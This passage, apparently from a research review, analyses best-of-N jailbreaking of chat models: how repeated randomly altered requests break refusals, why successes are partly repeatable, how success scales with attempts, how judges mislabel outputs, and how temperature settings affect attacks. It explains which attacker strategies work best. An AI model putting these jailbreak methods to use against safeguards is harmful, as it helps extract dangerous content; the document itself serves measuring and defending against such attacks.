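and 500 attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Regenerating the plain request 500 times would succeed about 0.05% of the time. A user who altered the request once and then regenerated 500 times would do only slightly better, at 0.5%, because that one version would almost certainly be a bad one. The advantage comes from altering the request again on every attempt.

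More spread wouldn't help against every request. Random misspellings could easily lower the average success rate for a request the model already answers half of the time, but there is little success to lose when the model almost always refuses. Altering the message also varies the responses without relying on sampling randomness, which is why best-of-N still worked when Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to zero.

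A chat product that limited only its regenerate button would therefore leave the stronger attack open, because the user could still edit the message or paste a slightly different version into a new chat.

### Whether a successful version works again

Hughes and colleagues then took each altered request that had worked and sent it 100 more times unchanged. If the search had found a reliable way past the model's training, the same text should have kept working.

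| Model | Share of repeats that were harmful |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% |

These six figures average 29%. The paper also gives conflicting averages of 20%, 30% and 32%, so the figures for the separate models are safer to use. Successful images were slightly less repeatable, averaging 25%.

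Hughes and colleagues conclude that best-of-N exploits randomness in the system rather than discovering reliable patterns. When they looked for patterns, they found no clear relationship between the successful alterations and the subject of the request. They also gave the models lists of successful and failed versions, and the models didn't identify any difference between them.

Luck alone can't explain the results, at least for Sonnet. If every altered version of a request had the same chance of working, a version that had worked once would be no better than any other. Fifty attempts succeeded on only 34% of the requests to Sonnet (43% of those that ever succeeded), so a single altered attempt must succeed much less often on average. Yet versions that had already worked did so again 46% of the time, so the search was finding wordings to which Sonnet was unusually vulnerable.

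The evidence for GPT-4o is less clear. Altered messages that had succeeded did so again 24% of the time, but 42% of all requests succeeded within 50 attempts, so easy requests could account for much of that rate. A breakdown by the number of attempts each request had needed would settle the question, because a version that first succeeded on the five-thousandth attempt should almost never succeed again if its success was pure luck.

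An attacker can still use a version that works only 24% of the time, since getting a second harmful answer would take about four attempts on average. The low repeatability makes a reported jailbreak harder for the developer to reproduce and study, because one failed replay is weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work. Blocking the exact text of known successes wouldn't help much, since a new search produces different text.

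Random alterations also combine well with other attacks, such as many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the conversation with invented exchanges where the assistant complies with harmful requests. On its own, the version that Hughes and colleagues built succeeded on 6% of requests to Sonnet. With random alterations added, it reached 74% in 274 attempts, while best-of-N alone had needed about 6,000.

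### Circuit breakers under repeated attack

Beyer and colleagues made 1,000 plain attempts per request on a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers and succeeded on 9% of requests. Hughes and colleagues attacked a model of the same kind with up to 10,000 altered attempts per request and succeeded on 52%. The larger number of attempts must account for some of the difference, and the studies used different judges, so we can't say how much comes from the alterations.

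The training still helped, since best-of-N broke 94% of requests on the ordinary Llama model. It also changed which requests were hard to break. Difficulty on the circuit-breaker model correlated only 0.3 to 0.5 with difficulty on the others, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that circuit breakers protect differently from ordinary refusal training.

Hughes and colleagues also tested Cygnet, a model from the security company Gray Swan that combined circuit breakers with other, undisclosed defences. With up to 6,000 altered attempts per request, the attack succeeded on only 5% of requests. The success rate rose to 67% after they added a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation, to make the model copy the request's irregular formatting in its reply.

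In 90% of the responses that the judge marked as harmful for the higher figure, Cygnet's defence had triggered and printed a notice, but only after the model had revealed some harmful information. These responses are successes under a standard that counts partial answers, but someone who needed complete instructions would often have received only the beginning. The 5% figure also better fits a product where users can edit their own messages but not the system prompt.

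### What is known about newer models

There appears to be no public retest of the full attack on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is a short addition to the NeurIPS version of the paper, in which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) report that best-of-N also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that letting a model reason for longer reduced the success of many attacks, often towards zero. The two results are compatible because even a very low success rate per attempt can make at least one success likely over thousands of attempts.

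Limited computing capacity is one reason for the gap. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) made about 10,000 attempts per request on mid-sized open-weight models and succeeded on most of them, but reports that there wasn't enough computing capacity to repeat the work on frontier models. Tests of the latest models tend to leave out long searches. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tried jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other flagship models of mid-2026, but without any loop that adapts to the model's replies.

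Newer models resist disguised text much better when the attacker has few attempts. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 on resistance to attacks that write the request in a cipher. Claude's score rose from 72 in version 3.5 to 99.9 in version 4.5, and OpenAI's rose from 65 for GPT-4o to 97 for GPT-5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study with the panel of five judges, tried six fixed disguises on each of 7,826 harmful requests. Only 0.17% of these attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

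We can't predict from those rates how well best-of-N would work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 0.6% of plain requests on the first try, but it answered 78% of them within 10,000 altered attempts. A longer search on Fable 5 might find little more if the few successes all came from a handful of requests the model is prone to answer, but could find many more if many requests each have a small chance of succeeding. Franco tried each fixed disguise only once per request, so we can't tell from the data which is true.

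Repeated attempts still helped against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a different attack succeeded for 12% of requests with a single attempt and for 44% within the full query limit.

Attacks that search for a working prompt give better evidence of progress. In PAIR, for example, an attacking model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. On the *aiXamine* scale, resistance to PAIR rose from 41 for Claude 3.5 to 96 for Claude 4.5, and from 5 for GPT-4o to 75 for GPT-5. Gemini 3 scored only 20. Franco ran PAIR on Opus 4.8 with up to 12 rewrites in each of eight parallel streams, and 7.7% of these searches ended in a confirmed jailbreak. By comparison, 100 random alterations had broken 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The requests, judges and attacks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that best-of-N would also break fewer requests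 on recent Claude models.

That doesn't mean each release will be safer than the last. Franco tested all three Claude models in the study with two kinds of attack, a branching search for better prompts and a single persuasive rewording. Their combined success rate was 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1. The tests of Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the increase.

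## Predicting ten thousand attempts from a hundred

A full best-of-N search costs hundreds or thousands of dollars per model, and a developer would have to repeat it for every release. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the result of a long search from a short one. Hughes and colleagues did so by fitting a curve to their success rates:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. The left side is zero when the attack has broken every request, and close to that point it nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken. A relationship like this, in which a quantity changes with a fixed power of *N*, is called a power law.

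For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later fit to the same data gives *a* = 3.44 and *b* = 0.31. With those values, the predicted success rate is 44% after 100 attempts and 82% after 10,000, not far from the measured 41% and 78%. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the negative logarithm of the success rate.

Hughes and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it to 10,000. For text, the forecasts missed the measured success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts to 7,200 attempts missed by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with high success rates.

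### Why unequal requests produce a power law

A power law is surprising here. If a request has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$. This shrinks exponentially, so every further 100 attempts cut it by the same factor. Under a power law, each further cut by the same factor takes ten times as many attempts as the last.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the requests' unequal difficulty. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the rate varies by request. Easy requests succeed early, so the average failure rate comes to depend on a shrinking group of very hard ones. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, this average follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only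 if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, where *p* is a request's chance of success on a single attempt.

The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, has this property. Its two parameters, *α* and *β*, set the density of requests at each value of *p*:

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is a constant that makes the total equal 1. The average chance of success is *α*/(*α* + *β*). To get the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts, we average $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution:

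$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When *N* is large, the second fraction approaches $N^{-\alpha}$, which leaves

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

This is the power law that Hughes and colleagues found, with *b* equal to *α*, because −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR when ASR is close to 100%.

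Setting *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 49.5 gives an average success rate of 1% per attempt. The table compares this benchmark with one where every request has exactly a 1% chance.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Unequal requests averaging 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The two benchmarks give identical results in a single-attempt test and almost identical results after ten attempts. But breaking 99% of the requests takes 459 attempts per request in the benchmark where all requests are equally hard, and about 490,000 in the one where difficulty varies. The requests that survive *N* attempts are mostly those with a chance below about 1 in *N* of being broken on any one attempt. In the benchmark with varying difficulty, 8% of requests have a chance below 1 in 10,000, and 7% survive 10,000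 attempts.

For a given average success rate per attempt, differences in difficulty between requests can only lower the share that succeed at least once over many attempts. If the average is 1%, that share can be anywhere from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts. It is 1% if the model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spread of difficulty in Hughes and colleagues' data matched a curve with the required shape for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but not for Llama 3 8B. Against Llama, the attack broke every request within the limit, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

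The program stopped trying each request after its first success, so the data are less informative than a full 10,000 attempts per request would be. A single success after 40 attempts, for example, does little to show whether the true chance is 1% or 5%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early departs from their assumption of independent attempts, but they consider the effect on their account minor.

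Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest two possible reasons for this spread of difficulty in benchmarks. Designers may deliberately include a range of difficulty, and researchers may pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of test requests as well as the model, and a developer can't assume it holds for a different set of requests.

### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

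If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a tester can estimate that spread from a small sample and calculate the rest of the curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a forecasting method based on this idea.

An obvious alternative, putting each request's success rate over 100 attempts into the formula for repeated attempts, gives wrong predictions for hard requests. A request that fails all 100 times has a measured rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed, even though its true chance could easily be 1 in 500.

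SABER instead treats the measured counts as noisy evidence about the whole group of requests. With *K* requests, *n* attempts at each and $k_i$ successes on request *i*, it picks the *α* and *β* that make the observed counts most likely, by maximising

$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{B(\alpha+k_i,\;\beta+n-k_i)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

This is a Beta-binomial estimate. It allows for the fact that some requests without a success are merely difficult. The version of SABER that performed best in most tests then starts from the measured success rate at *n* attempts and uses *α* to extend it:

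$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the unequal benchmark above, starting from 43% at 100 attempts, this gives 82% at 1,000 and 94% at 10,000. The exact values are 78% and 93%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini in three ways: with the random text alterations of best-of-N, with a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and with a reasoning model that rewrites requests. Two judges scored every response, which made twelve combinations. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method missed by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the twelve separate results average 1.66.)

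The text-alteration attack on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on 92.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. SABER had predicted 89.4%, closer than the simpler method's 77.2%.

In half of the twelve combinations, the attack eventually succeeded on more than 97% of the requests, which left little room for large forecasting errors. SABER's largest error, 6 points, came from one of the harder combinations. Its forecasts also covered only a tenfold increase in attempts, and Feng and colleagues didn't check the judges against human judgments.

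The simplified large-*N* formula works well when *β* is below 2, which Feng and colleagues say is typical of the attacks they studied, but a model that rarely fails will usually have a much larger *β*. In the worked example, where *β* is 49.5, the formula gives 30% at 100 attempts instead of 43%. Feng and colleagues' correction brings the answer back to 43%.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated that text alterations would succeed on 95% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts. The measured number was 484.

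Their results also show why a ranking based on single attempts can mislead. On GPT-4.1 mini, the trained suffix-writer succeeded more often than random alterations on the first attempt. By the fifteenth attempt, the random alterations had overtaken it, and by the thousandth they led by 93% to 75%. The suffix-writer presumably succeeded on the same requests repeatedly, while the alterations succeeded on a wider range of requests.

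### When success rises faster than a power law

A power law depends on some requests being almost impossible to break. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied what happens when a strong attack leaves no such requests. They added adversarial text to each request, using GCG and a similar method, AutoDAN, and then sampled many responses.

Without the added text, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power law. With it, the share fell faster on the weaker models, and Halder and colleagues fitted a formula with an extra exponential term:

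$$1-\text{ASR@}k\approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

Here *k* is the number of samples, and *C*, *ν* and *μ* are constants. The value of *μ* depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, *μ* is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has, say, a 1% chance of success on each attempt, *μ* is about 0.01, and the exponential term starts to dominate after a few hundred attempts.

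Halder and colleagues saw a clear exponential effect on Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack. This suggests its training still made some requests almost unbreakable, although two models are too few to establish a general rule.

They also built a simplified mathematical model of text generation, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, possible replies fall into clusters, some of them unsafe, and adversarial text makes the unsafe clusters more likely. Weak adversarial text leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while strong adversarial text gives every request a minimum chance of an unsafe reply. The simplified model reproduces both curves, but its replies are strings of two symbols, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

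### Separating altered prompts from repeated replies

Marco Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both the power law and the change to exponential growth. Earlier forecasts counted every attempt alike, but Biroli separates the number of altered prompts, *N*, from the number of completions per prompt, *M*. In a chat product, *N* corresponds to editing the message and *M* to pressing the regenerate button.

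At a temperature of 1, Biroli writes the chance that one completion is unsafe as

$$p=e^{-(A+h)}$$

where *A* is a barrier belonging to the request, and *h* is an additional barrier that depends on the particular alteration. A lucky alteration has an *h* close to zero. Across requests, *A* follows a bell curve, and so does the logarithm of the parameter that sets how large *h* tends to be. The means and spreads of these two curves, plus the correlation between them, make five numbers that describe a model's response to a given kind of alteration.

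The success rate then follows from averaging over alterations and then over requests, with angle brackets marking the averages:

$$\text{ASR@}(N,M)=\Big\langle\,1-\big[\,\big\langle(1-p)^M\big\rangle_{\text{alterations}}\,\big]^N\Big\rangle_{\text{requests}}$$

For the same total number of responses, a new alteration is therefore always at least as good for the attacker as another reply to an old one. Regenerating works almost as well for the first few replies, then becomes less useful because an alteration that has failed repeatedly is probably a bad one. This helps explain why altering requests beat plain resampling in Hughes and colleagues' tests.

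Biroli tested the model on five small open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The two main ones, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received 400 AdvBench requests each, and the other three received 100. For the two main models, Biroli made 100 alterations of every request and sampled 300 completions for each alteration, and separately sampled one completion for each of 10,000 alterations.

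Biroli made most of these alterations by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, rather than by misspelling words. This requires access to the model's parameters. The same equations fitted a smaller test that used the character edits from best-of-N, but with different values for the five numbers. Because Biroli tuned the noise so that a typical request succeeded 1% to 5% of the time, the results don't show how vulnerable these models are to an ordinary user.

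### An exponent that keeps rising

Under a true power law, the exponent stays the same however long the attack runs. On the 7B model, with Granite Guardian as the judge, it rose from 0.33 at 30 alterations to 0.49 at 100 and 0.89 at 3,000. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. In Biroli's model, the exponent rises because extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the attack runs out of them sooner.

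When the exponent rises, a power law fitted to early attempts will underestimate later success. Hughes and colleagues saw this error on the models with the highest success rates. SABER's forecasts were also too low in nine of the twelve combinations.

Biroli compared three forecasts, each based on up to 100 alterations, with the results measured for 100 to 10,000 alterations. The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast was off in predicting the share of requests still unbroken, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

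| Model and judge | Biroli's model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Biroli's model was the most accurate in every row. It also did better than the Beta distribution when Biroli fitted both to half of the requests and predicted the other half. But most of these differences would look small in percentage points. If 4% of requests remain unbroken, a forecast that gets that share wrong by a factor of 1.7 puts the success rate at 93% or 98% instead of 96%.

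The better forecast used 100 alterations of each request and 300 completions of each alteration. That is 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the 10,000-attempt search it predicted. SABER used 100 responses per request, but it predicted only as far as 1,000 attempts. Neither study shows that 100 responses are enough to predict 10,000 attempts accurately.

### The hardest request in the test set

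Biroli also has a different explanation for exponential growth. A benchmark contains a limited number of requests, so once an attack has broken nearly all of them, the average depends on the hardest one. The chance that this request resists every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as it does for any single request. The benchmark's curve then bends even if the curve for all possible requests would have kept its earlier shape.

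If this is right, the bend should come later in a larger benchmark, because its hardest request will usually be harder. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the bend did come later in larger subsets.

Biroli's explanation could also account for the pattern Halder and colleagues saw. Adversarial text makes every request easier, including the hardest, so an attack would reach the bend sooner on the same benchmark. But Biroli didn't rerun their experiments, and says the barrier model doesn't describe attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN that improve their text step by step. Repeating Halder and colleagues' tests on benchmarks of different sizes would help settle the question.

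A judge's mistakes can produce the same bend. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses to every request, even the hardest requests will appear to succeed at least 0.5% of the time, however safe the model is, and this makes the measured curve exponential.

This happens in Biroli's data. On the 3B model, the bend came at about 111 alterations with Granite's labels. With HarmBench labels, it didn't appear within 10,000, and the fitted model placed it at around 20,000. To find out which judge was more accurate, Biroli read 500 of the 3B model's responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and left out 37 that were too hard to decide.

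| Judge's verdict | Share that Biroli found harmful |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Granite | 14% |
| Flagged by HarmBench | 79% |
| Flagged by both | 88% |
| Cleared by both | 3% |

On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, so the early bend came mostly from Granite's false alarms. When both judges had to agree, 39 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after 10,000 alterations, compared with none under Granite's labels.

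HarmBench had higher precision, but it caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, compared with 85% for Granite. The 3% in the last row is the share of cleared responses that were harmful, based on 3 out of 96. The judges cleared about 3.8 million of the 4 million responses, so if the 3% is accurate, they missed roughly four times as many harmful responses as they found between them. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

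A model can therefore forecast a judge's verdicts well without forecasting harm well. Biroli's model predicted the later labels well under both judges, even though most of Granite's flags were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a search stops at the first flag, the judge also influences which responses exist for anyone to check later.

### What developers report

Anthropic has reported success rates for prompt injection at several attempt counts. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A model could resist one much better than the other, so the prompt-injection figures don't show how often a user could get a harmful answer by trying again.

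It is unclear whether any leading developer's current system cards give the same breakdown for jailbreaks. A single-attempt rate would not be enough to predict the success rate over many attempts, since a 1% average could become anything from 1% to 63% after 100 plain retries. Editing the message could raise the rate further, because the 1% applies only to the original wording.

A second figure, at 100 attempts, would narrow the range considerably. The number of successes on each request would be even more useful, because it shows how much the success rate varies between requests. Feng and colleagues have released SABER as a free software package that needs only the number of attempts and successes for each request. A developer could therefore let others make their own forecasts by publishing these counts, without revealing any prompts or responses.

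## Temperature controls and their removal from Claude's API

Every success rate reported so far depends partly on how randomly the model picked its words. A developer who can set the temperature, which controls that randomness, can change the odds of each attempt without rewording the request. Anthropic removed this setting from its new Claude models in April 2026.

### What temperature does to a rare answer

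Because the software divides every token's score *z* by the temperature *T* before turning scores into probabilities, the odds of a token that starts an answer against one that starts a refusal depend only on the temperature and the gap between their scores:

$$\frac{P(\text{answer})}{P(\text{refuse})}=e^{(z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{refuse}})/T}$$

The odds at temperature *T* are therefore the odds at *T* = 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root. Suppose a reply can open in only these two ways, and the answering token comes up once in a thousand attempts at *T* = 1.

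| Temperature | Chance of the answering token | Attempts for an even chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | about 690,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 70 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 23 |

The formula doesn't work at zero, so software handles a temperature of 0 by always picking the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Lowering the temperature can also help an attacker. If the answering token already has a 60% chance, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 69%, and greedy decoding picks it every time. A low temperature makes the model's most likely reply even more likely, whether that reply is a refusal or an answer.

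A real model chooses from many thousands of tokens, and a high temperature also makes the nonsensical ones more likely. Top-k and top-p reduce this problem by trimming unlikely tokens, and a top-k of 1 is the same as greedy decoding. Without enough trimming, high temperatures produce gibberish, as Beyer and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 8B.

### High temperatures on open-weight models

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presented an early attack of this kind. According to the summary in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), varying settings such as temperature was enough to make models with safety training give many more harmful responses. The attack requires control over the settings, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

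Newer trimming methods, such as min-p, have since made high temperatures more usable. They adjust the cut-off to how certain the model is at each step, so the text stays readable at temperatures that used to turn it into gibberish. This is useful for fiction and brainstorming, but it also removes some of the accidental protection that the gibberish provided.

Howard and colleagues measured the effect on seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They recorded each model's greedy response to 2,650 prompts, then drew ten responses to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. For prompts that a model had refused greedily, an average of 91.9% of the responses at a temperature of 2 were still coherent refusals, with a range of 84% to 98% across models. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and wasn't a refusal.

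Those percentages aren't jailbreak rates. Slightly more than half of the 2,650 prompts were ones a model should answer, including some that only sound dangerous, so some of the overturned refusals were probably mistakes. A response can also avoid refusing without giving any useful help.

### Best-of-N at temperature zero

If an attack relied mainly on the randomness of sampling, setting the temperature to zero should nearly stop it. Hughes and colleagues tested this by rerunning their full search, with up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, at a temperature of 0 instead of 1. The success rate on Claude 3 Opus fell by 0.7 percentage points, from 92% to about 91%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest fall among the text models, 27.7 points, from 50% to about 22%.

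By contrast, when Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 500 times at a temperature of 0, the later attempts added very little. Turning off the randomness therefore nearly disables attacks that use a regenerate button, but not attacks that edit the message each time. Temperature mattered more for spoken requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the audio models filter their input heavily, which would weaken the effect of the alterations and make the attack depend more on random sampling.

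They also ran their repeat test of successful altered messages at a temperature of 0.

| Model | Harmful repeats at temperature 1 | Harmful repeats at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 15% |

At a temperature of 0, a given message tended to either work nearly every time or fail nearly every time. Sonnet's average of 52% therefore suggests that about half of the successful messages had made a harmful answer the model's greedy response, while the other half had succeeded by chance during sampling. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 85% of the successes look like chance, which fits its large drop when Hughes and colleagues removed the sampling randomness.

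An attacker who has found a message of the first kind could lower the temperature to make it work more reliably. But the attacker would have to know which kind it was, and the gain across all the winning messages was at most eight points.

### How much of the barrier depends on temperature

Biroli's account of best-of-N in *Escaping Alignment* offers a reason why temperature has a limited effect. Of the two barriers in that model, temperature affects only the alteration's barrier *h*, not the request's own barrier *A*:

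$$p=e^{-A-h/T}$$

The chance of a harmful reply can't rise above $e^{-A}$ at any temperature. For example, a request with *A* = 1.8 and an alteration with *h* = 2.2 together give a 1.8% chance at a temperature of 1, 0.2% at 0.5 and 3.8% at 1.5. If temperature acted on the whole barrier, the chance would vary much more, from 0.03% at 0.5 to 6.9% at 1.5.

To test the formula, Biroli attacked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using 100 requests with 100 alterations of each. The formula's predictions, made from the data at a temperature of 1, had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of the version in which the whole barrier depends on temperature. That version overstated the effect of temperature in both directions.

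In a smaller run of 30 requests, with four alterations of each, the Granite judge flagged 3.1% of responses at a temperature of 0.5, 5.6% at 1 and 9.8% at 1.5. In the two-token calculation, a 5.6% chance at a temperature of 1 would become 0.35% at 0.5 and 13% at 1.5, so the real model was much less sensitive to temperature, especially to cooling. One likely reason is that a whole reply can turn harmful in many ways, and for some alterations the harmful reply is already nearly the most likely one.

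These rates rely on Granite's labels, and when Biroli checked Granite's flags on the same model, most were false alarms. The stricter HarmBench classifier found about a tenth as many successes in the small run, too few to show whether alterations mattered less at higher temperatures, as they did under Granite's labels. The temperature tests also cover only one small model and one kind of alteration, Biroli's added noise. The split into two barriers is a promising explanation, but these numbers are not a sound basis for estimating what temperature does to a frontier model.

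### Why temperature zero isn't fully repeatable

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same request should produce the same reply every time, but on a hosted service it sometimes doesn't. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to factors such as distributed inference, in which many processors share the work of running a model, and small variations in floating-point arithmetic.

Computers store most fractions approximately and round after each step, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A language model adds up a huge number of such values for every token. If the processors combine their partial results in a different order between requests, the token scores can differ in the last few digits.

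Rounding differences usually don't change the output, because the top token is well ahead. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects every later token. A request on the border between refusal and compliance could therefore get both responses at a temperature of 0. If the model refuses a request by a wide margin, repeating it would not change the result, since rounding can't close a large gap in scores. This is consistent with how little Hughes and colleagues gained from 500 plain attempts at temperature 0. They consider floating-point noise a small contributor to best-of-N compared with the alterations.

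Anthropic warned developers in its 2025 API reference that results would "not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's API used to accept any temperature from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. The company advised developers to stay near 0 for analysis and multiple-choice questions and near 1 for creative work. It first narrowed the options in 2025, when it told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, because a request that set both would fail.

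Claude Opus 4.7 restricted sampling controls much further. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date its launch to 16 April 2026 and warn of changes that would break existing code. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Opus 4.7 and later models. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby software development kit, lists the few values that still work.

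| Setting | Before | On models with the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | Only 1 |
| Top-p | Adjustable | Only 0.99 or higher |
| Top-k | Adjustable | No value accepted |

The reference page says the rule covers models "released after Claude Opus 4.6", but according to the release notes, developers can still change the settings on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out 12 days later. The rule does cover Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The release notes also warn that the settings can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2026.

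The migration guide gives no reason for the removal. Anthropic recommends prompting to guide the model's behaviour, and tells developers who had used a temperature of 0 for consistency that it "never guaranteed identical outputs". This advice doesn't mention jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that its text watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as Claude's, may be unreliable on older models if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason for the change in April, so attributing the change to either watermarking or security would be a guess.

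OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, ignores the three settings on Opus 4.7 without returning an error, so the request runs at the default temperature. A researcher who asked for a temperature of 0 there would get ordinary random sampling and could easily report it as greedy decoding.

### What the removal can achieve

Removing these controls did little to make repeated attempts harder. Claude's temperature never went above 1, and top-p and top-k can only narrow the choice of tokens, so the removal took away the less random settings and left everyone with the most random one. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, best-of-N consistently worked better at a temperature of 1 than at 0, so an attacker making repeated attempts would already have chosen 1.

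Attackers can no longer lower the temperature to make a successful message more reliable. Doing so added about six points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but sending the message a second time helps far more. If a message works 46% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed about 71% of the time.

The removal also takes a useful control away from honest developers. A company that built a customer-service tool on Claude could once have set the temperature to 0, which would have made rare bad replies rarer and given a user who pressed regenerate nearly the same refusal each time. Safety testers can no longer use greedy decoding to check whether a jailbreak has changed Claude's most likely reply or produced an unlikely one by chance. They have to send the same message many times and count how often the jailbreak works.

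Removing the temperature control would help more on a service that allowed temperatures well above 1. Howard and colleagues found that refusals gave way to compliance within ten attempts at a temperature of 2, and a lower ceiling would deny attackers that setting.

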